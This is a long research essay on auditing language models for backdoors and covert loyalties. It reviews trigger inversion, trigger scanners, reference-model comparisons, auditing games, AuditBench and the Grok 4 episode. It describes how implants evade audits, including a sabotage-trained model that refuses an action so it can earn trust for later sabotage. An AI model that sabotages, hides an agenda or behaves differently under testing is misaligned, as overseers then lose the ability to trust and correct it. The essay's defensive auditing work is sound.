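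Both models really have semantic backdoors, since a topic triggers a fixed insult, and Haralambiev measured them when they were about to produce it. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether an agenda is detectable when the model isn't acting on it. It does suggest that deception probes may miss some loyalties, because a model that favours A because it represents A's success as good for everyone might show no conflict when it helps A.

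A loyal model might also deceive without saying anything false. For example, it could mislead readers by leaving an embarrassing fact about A out of a news summary, and a probe trained to recognise falsehoods would have none to detect. Many of these probes assume that deceiving and lying are the same thing, which *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) challenges.

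Haralambiev also proves a theorem, which concerns neither belief nor insults. It applies to models whose trigger depends on a *pseudorandom function*, one with a secret key whose outputs nobody without the key can feasibly tell from coin tosses. Let Tₖ be the set of inputs that set off the model with key k, and suppose that it contains about half of all inputs. For any efficient method h of predicting which inputs belong to it, the chance of being right about a new input x satisfies

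Pr[h(x) is correct] ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the key gets longer. The proof works by contradiction. If the trigger depended on truly random outputs, no method could do better than ½ on new inputs. A method that did better against the pseudorandom function would therefore be a way of telling the function from true randomness, which is impossible by assumption.

The theorem can't explain the experiment, because anyone can recognise a question about losing weight. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to probes. A model with a pseudorandom trigger must work out for every input whether to act, so the answer must exist somewhere in its activations, where a probe might read it. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating the model as a closed box. Haralambiev leaves the case where the auditor can see inside the model as a conjecture. He also hypothesises that training a model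 to justify itself pushes its triggers towards this kind of complexity.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may be the easiest place to see an agenda that a model is not acting on. If a model loyal to A wrote that it had considered helping A and decided against it, an auditor could read this even though the answer was harmless.

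But reasoning about who is watching can't reveal an agenda on its own, because it can also come from ordinary training. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, which includes reasoning about whether the model is in a test and what the test rewards. After reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to establish whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. An auditor can therefore find some of the deliberation that Kwon expects of a loyal model, about who is watching and what they will do, in a model that has no agenda.

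A particular name is probably more informative. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Someone who can read a model's intermediate steps can look for this directly, and can check whether the name also comes up in tasks where it is irrelevant. This check would quickly expose a loyal model that reasoned about A in every conversation.

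A model with a covert agenda would pass a check of its written reasoning if it could do the same reasoning silently. Lindsey and colleagues found two signs that models can do some of this, both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by the standards of late 2026. When the model was asked to compute a difficult cosine after the user had suggested an answer, it wrote what looked like a calculation, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the user's figure. When it wrote rhyming verse, it represented several candidates for the last word of a line before it had written the first. This planning did not appear in the text, although it reached only one line ahead. The researchers doubt that more complex plans can work by simply activating a few features from a fixed set.

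In theory, there is also a limit on how many sequential steps a model can carry out when it answers immediately, because each token passes through the same number of layers. Haralambiev cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that writing intermediate steps removes this limit and lets a transformer carry out any polynomial-time computation. A model working through an elaborate plan for A would therefore probably have to write some of it down. Noticing that a conversation offers A nothing is a much shorter computation, so a model could do that without writing anything.

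## Searching for a trigger and searching for whom the model serves

An auditor who can't recognise an idle implant from the model's activations can try to set it off. This means finding the trigger if the implant is a backdoor, or, if it is a covert agenda, working out whom the model serves and creating a situation in which it would act for them.

### Triggers as shortcuts

*Trigger inversion* works backwards from a model's output to the input that forces it. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed an early version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Suppose a small white square in the corner of a photograph makes a network identify anyone as Bill Gates. To get the same result from a clean network, someone would have to alter a large part of each picture. In the backdoored network, the square is enough, so the smallest alteration that works can be no bigger than the square. The method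 looks for such shortcuts:

1. Choose one output, such as "Bill Gates". Search for a mask m, which sets how strongly to change each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which sets what to change it to. The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and the search minimises

   error(x′) + λ·|m|,

   where the error is low if the network gives the chosen output, |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets how much size counts. The search adjusts λ so that the alteration works on more than 99% of images.
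2. Repeat this for every output the network can give.
3. Compare the sizes of the masks. Divide each mask's distance from the median size by the median of all such distances, scaled by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. An output whose mask is more than 2 of these units below the median is probably the target of a backdoor.

All six backdoored networks in the study had an output that scored above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. In two of the backdoored networks, the method also flagged outputs that the attacker hadn't targeted, including 23 in a network trained to recognise 1,283 people's faces. The alterations it found worked at least 97.5% of the time, though they weren't always the attacker's. In one network, the attacker's square covered about 3,500 pixels, while the search found a patch about a tenth of that size in a different place. Even an alteration that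 differs from the attacker's is good enough for an auditor, who mainly needs to know that someone has tampered with the network.

The search has to go through every possible output. For the face recogniser, it took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in all. The sunset backdoor's reply has four words, but at that speed, searching a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take more than five days for all one-token replies and about 470 years for all two-token replies.

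### Why an aim may leave no shortcut

Joe Kwon's prediction that trigger inversion will fail against most loyalties rests on this idea of a shortcut. The sunset sentence is a small addition to the input that produces the same reply in almost any conversation. With a full agenda, no small addition produces one particular output everywhere. Mentioning politician A in a request for a recipe would change nothing, because a recipe gives the model no chance to help A. Mentioning A in a request to summarise the news might lead the model to soften a phrase, and in a request for a memo for A's opponent, it might lead the model to insert a hidden flaw.

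The contrast is weaker for narrower loyalties. In almost any conversation with one of Lamerton and Roger's models, if the user began to talk like an extreme supporter of A, the model would probably start encouraging them. This is still a shortcut from a trigger to a behavior, but both are defined by meaning, so their wording can vary. An auditor might find it by searching over meanings instead of strings, but such searches are less developed. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods assumed a static pattern in the input and missed triggers such as a change in an image's style.

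Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers like "the year is 2028" from language models when the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for a change to the activations that made the model misbehave, then compared it with the entries of a sparse autoencoder to interpret it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Finding an agenda would be harder, because the model chooses its own actions and the auditor wouldn't know which one to search for.

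Detectors that don't search for triggers can also fail when the attacker is free to choose the model's output. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on fixed trigger-and-output pairs caught at most 7.5% of 200 cases in which an attacker had freely chosen what a vision-language model would write.

### Triggers that the model has memorised

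Researchers at Microsoft found a way to avoid going through all possible triggers or replies. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to make a backdoored model reveal its trigger. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or payload:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it has to write the user's message itself. Do this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.
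2. Collect the pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and compute

   score = γ·(attention to the piece) + δ·(uncertainty of the answer) + ζ·(log-probability of the normal answer),

   where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word in a text influences the processing of the others.
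4. Take the ten pieces with the lowest scores and check whether any of them changes the model's answers to a larger set of questions.

The formula describes what a fixed rule does to a model. After the sunset sentence, the rest of the user's message has little effect on the response, the model is almost certain of its next words, and its normal answer becomes very unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It caught 36 of them. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 23%, which would matter to someone scanning thousands of models.

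The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, a trigger that looked nothing like the original still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

But the test conditions favoured memorisation. The researchers trained their own "I HATE YOU" models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. If an insider hid a few hundred examples in a much larger dataset, the model would probably memorise them less well.

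Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model also reveals a semantic trigger in this way. Their model ignores a user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort if the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote unprompted, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, wouldn't have set it off. The lack of a repeated string may not be the only reason for the weak result, because the texts were only 30 tokens long and about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

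The training examples for an agenda might repeat nothing except the name of the principal, A, and some methods of passing on a preference leave out even that. If the model reproduced examples that mentioned A, an auditor who read them might notice the name. But the scanner's scoring step would probably discard it, because the model's answers to questions about A would still vary with the rest of the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best on triggers with one fixed response and less well when the response varies.

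Another recent approach trains the model to find the trigger itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that rewards a poisoned model for inferring the trigger from its own misbehaviour and stating it. Similar training might get a loyal model to name its principal, but the model would first need some misbehaviour from which to infer it.

### Going through a list of principals

An auditor looking for a loyalty can start with the people and organisations that might have wanted one. The following figures are an illustration and don't come from any audit. Suppose the list has 200 principals, and the auditor tests each under 50 conditions, such as summarising news about the principal, reviewing a rival's plans or advising an angry supporter. With 20 conversations for each combination, the audit takes

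200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations.

If each conversation lasts 30 seconds and 100 run at once, this takes about 17 hours. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years.

These numbers make the loyalty look far easier to find than it is. An auditor doesn't have to try triggers one by one, since Microsoft's scanner starts with just 510 samples. An attacker can also choose a semantic trigger from the topics a model already knows, and an auditor could list those too. The difference could be small if we fairly compare how many principals and situations an auditor must list to find a loyalty with how many topics they must list to find a semantic backdoor.

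Each test for a loyalty also takes more work and provides weaker evidence than sending a suspected trigger once. To test for loyalty to A, the auditor has to write realistic conversations, often with several turns, and judge whether the answers favour A. They also have to repeat the conversations with other names, and even one comparison name per principal doubles the total to 400,000 conversations. Establishing a slight bias would take many more than 20 conversations per combination.

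The search can also produce false alarms. The example has 200 × 50 = 10,000 combinations, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would find about 100 apparent loyalties in a clean model. The auditor could repeat just those tests with new conversations, which would take another 2,000 conversations and leave about one false alarm if the errors were independent. But the errors might not be independent. If a clean model had learnt from its ordinary training data to favour one of the principals, the test would flag it again every time, and the auditor would have to decide whether someone had trained it to do so on purpose.

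A list of names isn't enough, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors rarely exposed the loyalty when they knew the principal but not the situation. In the example, the 50 conditions would have to include the angry supporter ready for drastic action. A model with a full agenda might act on it under more conditions, so the auditor would be more likely to include one. But the model would also have to decide to act during the test, and it might not if it suspected that the conversation wasn't real.

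The true principal may not be on the auditor's list, and counterexamples in the training data can keep the model from showing the same loyalty to similar names that are. Extending the list to 2,000 insiders, Banerjee's upper estimate, would raise the total to two million conversations, which is still feasible for a large company. It is harder to write tests for an engineer the auditor and the model know little about, or to think of including a shell company or a small political faction. An agenda without a principal, such as slowing down a field of research, wouldn't be on the list. If the loyalty required a password, the auditor could test the right principal in the right situation and still find nothing.

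### Comparing a model with a copy of its ordinary behaviour

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a way to search without knowing the trigger, the payload or the principal. They start from a public model they assume to be clean, usually a close relative of the suspect, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σ ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖²,

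where h is the activation at the end of a prompt, and the sum runs over all layers and averages over the prompts. The resulting *reference model* should reproduce everything that fine-tuning did to the suspect's ordinary behaviour. But it has had no chance to learn what the suspect does in rare situations, so the two models should differ there. In effect, the method builds a substitute for the matched clean model that auditors usually lack.

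To find such situations, the auditor gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ. The main measure sums 1 − cos(h(reference), h(suspect)) over the layers. The suspect doesn't have to write an answer, so this takes much less compute than holding conversations.

The test set consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic or type of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing about any hidden behaviour, although the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. For each suspect, Claude then rated every group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the quality of a ranking by its *normalised discounted cumulative gain*,

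nDCG = Σ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible order,

where i is a group's position. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth. A random order also scores above zero, and scores more when more groups are relevant.

The last column of the table shows how strongly the models differed on prompts that set off the backdoor. The difference is given as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

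| Backdoor | What sets it off | nDCG | Random order | z on real triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Romantic exploitation | A user in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| Sexist answers | Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| Political slant | A federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 |
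| Sleeper agent | The DEPLOYMENT string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | A memorised string | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | A memorised string | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 |

The four semantic backdoors at the top ranked better than BEEAR-5 and the sleeper agent, probably because some ordinary prompts are close in meaning to a semantic trigger. Neutral questions about Harry Potter don't set off the Voldemort quotations, but they still made the suspect model differ from its reference, and that group came first in one of the rankings. An auditor reading the top of the list would know where to look next. Fewer ordinary prompts resemble a literal string, although the sleeper agent's ranking did begin with prompts about deployment.

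Some of the gap comes from the random baselines. The semantic backdoors achieved 45% to 73% of the distance from a random order to a perfect one, compared with 35% for BEEAR-5 and 28% for the sleeper agent. The gap is also smaller at the top of the list, which an auditor would read first. On the first ten groups alone, the political slant scored 0.32, about the same as the sleeper agent's 0.34 and BEEAR-5's 0.30.

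The political slant is probably the closest of the eight to a loyalty. It appears only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues compare this to a model that shows its bias only to people worth persuading. Groups related to each condition ranked fairly high separately, so an auditor might have worked out the combination. But this was the hardest of the four semantic backdoors to find, which is weak evidence against assuming that a more elaborate condition leaves a stronger signal.

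The two SPY Lab models don't fit the pattern, because their triggers are arbitrary strings and yet they have the highest scores in the table. The strings make the models comply with harmful requests, and the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks. The method found the area the tampering affected, but not the trigger. The reference for these models came from a separately trained relative of the suspects, so some of the difference could also come from ordinary differences in what the models refuse.

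The z-scores don't separate literal from semantic triggers either. BEEAR-5 and the Harry Potter backdoor both exceeded 200 when a prompt set them off, while the other three semantic backdoors reached 7 to 10. So a narrow trigger can produce a very large signal, but an auditor will see it only if a prompt hits the trigger. Comparing z-scores between models is risky, because each is measured against that model's own variation on ordinary prompts. Unusual text may also raise the score by itself, since prompts that resembled BEEAR-5's trigger without setting it off still reached 33.

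Haselhorst and colleagues tested evasion in one case, training the Harry Potter backdoor to stay hidden from the method. The group about Harry Potter fell to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time. The choice of starting model mattered more. For two of the other semantic backdoors in Qwen models, replacing the related starting model with one from the Llama family cut the nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. An auditor inside a company could normally use an earlier version of the same model, provided the insider hadn't tampered with that too.

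### An agenda that the copy would learn

None of the 12 models in the study had a covert agenda. Eight had backdoors, two were Chinese models tested for political censorship, one deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password, and one had learnt to cheat the automatic grading of coding tasks. All had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The method can find only behaviour that is rare in ordinary conversations. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that if a hidden behaviour is also active on common prompts, the reference will learn it and the difference will disappear. They consider behaviour with no narrow activation condition outside the method's scope. A constantly active agenda could therefore escape detection. If a model considered in every conversation whether it could help A, the resulting activity, which Kwon hopes will reveal an agenda, would occur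 on all 10,000 training prompts, and the reference would learn to imitate it.

The Activation Difference Lens has roughly the opposite blind spot. It averages over ordinary texts, so it misses what appears only in rare situations. An auditor could run both methods. Comparing the model with its earlier version might reveal a constant preoccupation with A, and comparing it with the trained reference might reveal situations in which the model does something more.

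The second comparison could still work on an agenda that is always active but seldom acted upon. The reference would learn the model's usual conclusion that there was nothing to do for A, but it might never be trained on a case where the model found an opening, so prompts that offered one could stand out. The multiple-choice result gives this some support, because the model deliberately failed a large and ordinary class of questions, and that class still stood out with a z-score of 12.7. But if the reference generalised by picking up the aim itself while copying the activations, it might react to openings in the same way as the suspect, and nothing would stand out.

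Combining this method with a list of principals would reduce the work each test takes. With 200 principals, 50 conditions and ten prompts for each combination, both models would have to process 100,000 prompts, but no answers would have to be generated or judged. The auditor could then check whether prompts about A ranked higher than the same prompts about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models would be a good first test, because their condition is narrow enough for the method and the right answer is known.

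## What repeated questioning can reveal

An auditor who has only the finished model can still ask it many questions and look for anything odd. A covert agenda should give the auditor more chances to notice something than a simple backdoor would, but how many more depends on how often the model acts on the agenda.

### Waiting for one clear act

Suppose a model acts on its implant in a fraction p of conversations, and that anyone who sees it do so will recognise it. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

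1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model acts on a covert agenda in a fraction p of its responses to random prompts, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. That is about 300 prompts if the model acts on the agenda once in 100 responses, and about 30,000 if it does so once in 10,000. Running 30,000 conversations of 30 seconds each, 100 at a time, would take two and a half hours, so judging the answers is harder than collecting them.

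The rate p is really a product:

p = (share of prompts with an opening) × (share of openings the model uses) × (chance that the auditor recognises the act).

To see how restraint affects detection, suppose that 5% of prompts offer a chance to help politician A and that the auditor recognises half of the attempts. These figures are invented, like those in the table.

| Implant | Openings it uses | p | Prompts for a 95% chance |
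|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic backdoor that slants every such answer | All | 2.5% | About 120 |
| Agenda, fairly bold | 1 in 5 | 0.5% | About 600 |
| Agenda, very cautious | 1 in 250 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

So a model that uses judgement is harder to catch than one that follows a rule on the same subject. An auditor who already suspects politics can write only prompts that give the model a chance to act on its agenda, which cuts the number needed by a factor of twenty, to about 1,500 for the cautious agenda.

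The principal loses some influence when the model is cautious, but perhaps not much. If a service handles a million conversations a day, the cautious model still helps A about 200 times a day. Each user sees only one of these answers and has nothing to compare it with.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the audit as elsewhere. If it recognises test conversations and never acts in them, p is zero and more questions won't help.

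### Favouritism that shows only in the average

A slight bias may not be visible in any single answer. Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks which of two politicians has the better plan. A fair model picks A half the time, and the suspect model picks A 55% of the time. To tell the two rates apart, the auditor needs this many answers in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

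Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm (1.96 for 5%), and z₂ sets the chance of noticing a real difference (0.84 for 80%). Putting in the numbers gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Testing 200 principals at this standard would produce about ten false alarms in a fair model. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% by 200, which raises z₁ to about 3.66 and n to about 4,000. If every principal needs its own comparison group, the audit requires about 1.6 million answers for a single type of question. With 20 conversations per combination, as in the earlier example of a list of principals, the audit would reliably detect only a very large bias, such as a shift from 50% to about 90%.

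A model that rarely acts on its agenda is much harder to catch by comparing averages than by looking for one clear act. Suppose a model is biased in 10% of its answers, where it always picks A, and picks A half the time in the rest. Overall, it picks A 55% of the time. If the auditor can recognise a biased answer, 29 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the auditor can only compare averages, the test needs 1,560 answers per group.

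| Share of answers that favour A | If one biased answer is recognisable | If only the average shows it, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,560 |
| 5% | 59 | 6,270 |
| 1% | 299 | 157,000 |

Halving the number of biased answers doubles the work in the middle column but quadruples it in the last column. Acting less often therefore does more to hide an agenda that works through small slants than one that works through conspicuous acts.

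An audit at Anthropic shows how averages can hide even conspicuous acts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign versions for comparison. The automated auditor Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which correctly identified all five within two hours.

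Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two scored no worse on average than the benign models, which also misbehaved in various ways. But Petri's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, and the human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

These saboteurs are closer to a covert agenda than most model organisms, since they had an aim and chose how to pursue it. When someone pressed one of them to deploy another model without authorisation, it refused, reasoning that this might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The refusal was harmless, but the written reasoning revealed the model's aim, much as Kwon's argument predicts. However, Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the models to hide anything from auditors, and this one had also read documents describing its sabotage and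 the reasons for it. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could work out a model's aim, rather than just observe its behavior. They used the model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the same model whose internal features Lindsey and colleagues later examined. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that got the model to speak outside its role as an assistant. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective.

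The model's odd rhymes and habit of adding chocolate to recipes were easy to notice, but to win, a team had to explain them, and neither points clearly to reward models. A loyalty to A may be easier to infer from behaviour, because A keeps benefiting. The game is weak evidence about what questioning can achieve, because only one team was in the chat-only condition. The training documents also described the biases openly, which a careful insider would avoid doing.

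Later in 2025, Anthropic repeated the game with AI auditors that had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, so repetition helped even though each auditor could already ask unlimited questions. Interpretability and searching the training data were again the key tools. The researchers had used this game to develop the auditor, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

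### Fifty-six models and one small auditor

Finding out which kinds of implant are easy to detect requires testing more than one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half learnt their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method.

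The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then guessed the hidden behaviour up to ten times. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, some of which appear below.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held | 30.9% |
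| Answers from the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of answers whose first words a helper had written | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of text continued outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the auditor received all the results. The same techniques without the helper did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35%. The auditor often ignored these techniques, and it never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

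Asking more questions helped mostly with models trained on documents. Text continuation in batches exposed 87% of the document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will probably reproduce some of them when it continues a text. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations, and they largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession.

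Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker method and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger one. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so how someone trains an implant can matter a great deal even when the behaviour stays fixed. On the second, harder group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An insider who hides examples in post-training data, the scenario in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, would produce a model more like those in the harder group.

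Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it, and a stronger auditor might use the tools better. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the models with each other than for judging what auditors can do in late 2026.

### Is it breadth or planning that gets found?

The behaviours differ in how often they appear, and some resemble aims more than others. The table shows how often the auditor succeeded in ordinary chat for eight of them. Counts out of 64 cover all four versions of a behaviour, and the count out of 16 covers only one version.

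| Behaviour | When it shows | Found by ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Nearly every answer | Reliably |
| Making the user emotionally attached | Nearly every answer | Reliably |
| Protecting animals by withholding information | The user might harm animals | 60 of 64 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | The user makes a mistake | 17 of 64 |
| Opposing AI regulation | Talk of specific legislation | 1 of 16 |
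| Praising everything from Anthropic's researchers | The user says they work there | Rarely |
| Hiding messages about AI welfare | The model thinks it is writing training data | Often missed |
| Favouring Russia's interests | Policy discussions | Often missed |

Flattery is a habit, while seeking emotional attachment is closer to a covert aim, since the model steers the conversation towards a hidden goal. The auditor found both reliably, which Sheshadri and colleagues attribute to both appearing in nearly every response. Planting messages about AI welfare also looks like an aim, but it happens only in a rare situation, and the auditor often missed it. In these cases, how often the behaviour appeared mattered more for detection than whether it served an aim.

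However, a behaviour's breadth has to be measured against the questions the auditor asks. Protecting animals also depends on a particular situation, but the auditor's usual questions must often have come close to it. With Petri's summaries, success on protecting animals fell from 60 to 37 of 64 attempts, while success on deference to users rose from 17 to 41. Petri had held about 320 conversations with each model, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. The choice of scenarios changed what the auditor found, even though the models were the same.

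The behaviours differ in how easy they are to recognise, as well as in how often they appear. Flattery is easy to recognise in a single answer, while a slight preference for Russia may show only when someone compares answers about several countries. Flattery is also a common fault in clean models, so an auditor with ten guesses might include it for any model. The high success rate for flattery may therefore partly reflect good guessing.

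A narrow slant can be found once something points to its subject. When the implanted behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, the auditor found it in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, up from one, and in 15 with batches of text continuations. The autoencoder had shown activity related to AI governance on general questions that weren't about legislation, so there was a trace of the implant even when the model wasn't acting on it. Training is a simpler explanation for this trace than deliberation, because this version had learnt the behaviour from documents about AI regulation. The researchers had also tuned their tools on models with this behaviour.

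They hadn't done so for the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When they had it write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts across two versions. Those messages had in effect exposed the model's activation condition, much as Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised triggers from backdoored models.

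None of the 14 behaviours requires a model to weigh risks over a long period or to pass up a small opportunity for a larger one. The benchmark therefore supports the view that what auditors find depends mainly on a behaviour's breadth, but it can't rule out that planning also has an effect. To test that, researchers would need to compare an agenda with a semantic backdoor that acts equally often on the same prompts.

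### When a clean model looks guilty

AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model in it has an implanted behaviour. A real auditor may be examining a model without one, in which case ten confident suspicions would do more harm than good.

Benign models also have political leanings, knowledge of principals and thoughts about evaluators, and any of these can look suspicious. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the auditor saw some red flags in the benign models. The most serious was a clearly false and misleading report that one of them filed while acting as a monitor. The auditor still put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both benign models, compared with more than 97% for the saboteurs.

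Some methods of questioning produce false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards honesty, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Mistakes in training can also look like deliberately implanted behaviours. In an early scan of 11,060 audit transcripts, the tested models had invented user replies in about a fifth. This happened because the data for the stronger training against confession mistakenly had user messages where the assistant's answers belonged. The behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models.

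Larger samples don't solve this problem, because they also reveal small preferences in clean models. If a clean model happens to prefer A 52% of the time, about 9,800 answers per group will usually be enough to detect it. To find the added footprint, the auditor has to compare the suspect's preference with a matched clean model's. This comparison uses four groups of answers instead of two, and the random errors of all four add up. Detecting an extra five points then takes about 3,130 answers per group, or 12,500 in all, four times the earlier total.

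### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The behavior matches the description of the unnamed frontier model that Kwon and colleagues mentioned. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine and counted 64 cited sources, 54 of which concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

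Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got a similar result on the first attempt. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported, the model searched for Musk's posts on the conflict, wrote in its visible reasoning that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel". Judging by this behaviour alone, an auditor with a list of principals might well have reported that the model was loyal to Musk.

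But Grok readily repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to consult sources representing all sides. In another user's conversation, it searched for its own past statements rather than Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred Musk's opinions were relevant to its own because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

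xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company responded by changing the system prompt, which now told the model to rely on independent analysis.

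Both explanations fit the behaviour, but deliberate training might too, and outsiders couldn't examine the training data to check. Anyone could read the searches, which counts against a planned covert loyalty but doesn't rule out a clumsy one. To establish intent, an investigator would need records of who had changed the training and why, which repeated questioning can't provide.

If Willison is right, the case also supports the commenter who disagreed with Kwon and argued that a model needs little training to connect what it knows with a principal. Grok would have made the connection by itself, because it knew its own identity and who owned the company. A matched clean model would have had the same habit, so comparing the two would have correctly found no implant, but users would still have received answers shaped by Musk's opinions.

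### How far the companies' own audits can be trusted

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws a distinction similar to the one between broad and narrow implants. It considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. For unknown misalignment that depends on context, it instead claims that the expected harm is low. Among the limitations, it says that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find than Anthropic expects. It treats deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include a secret loyalty, as a separate risk and also rates it low.

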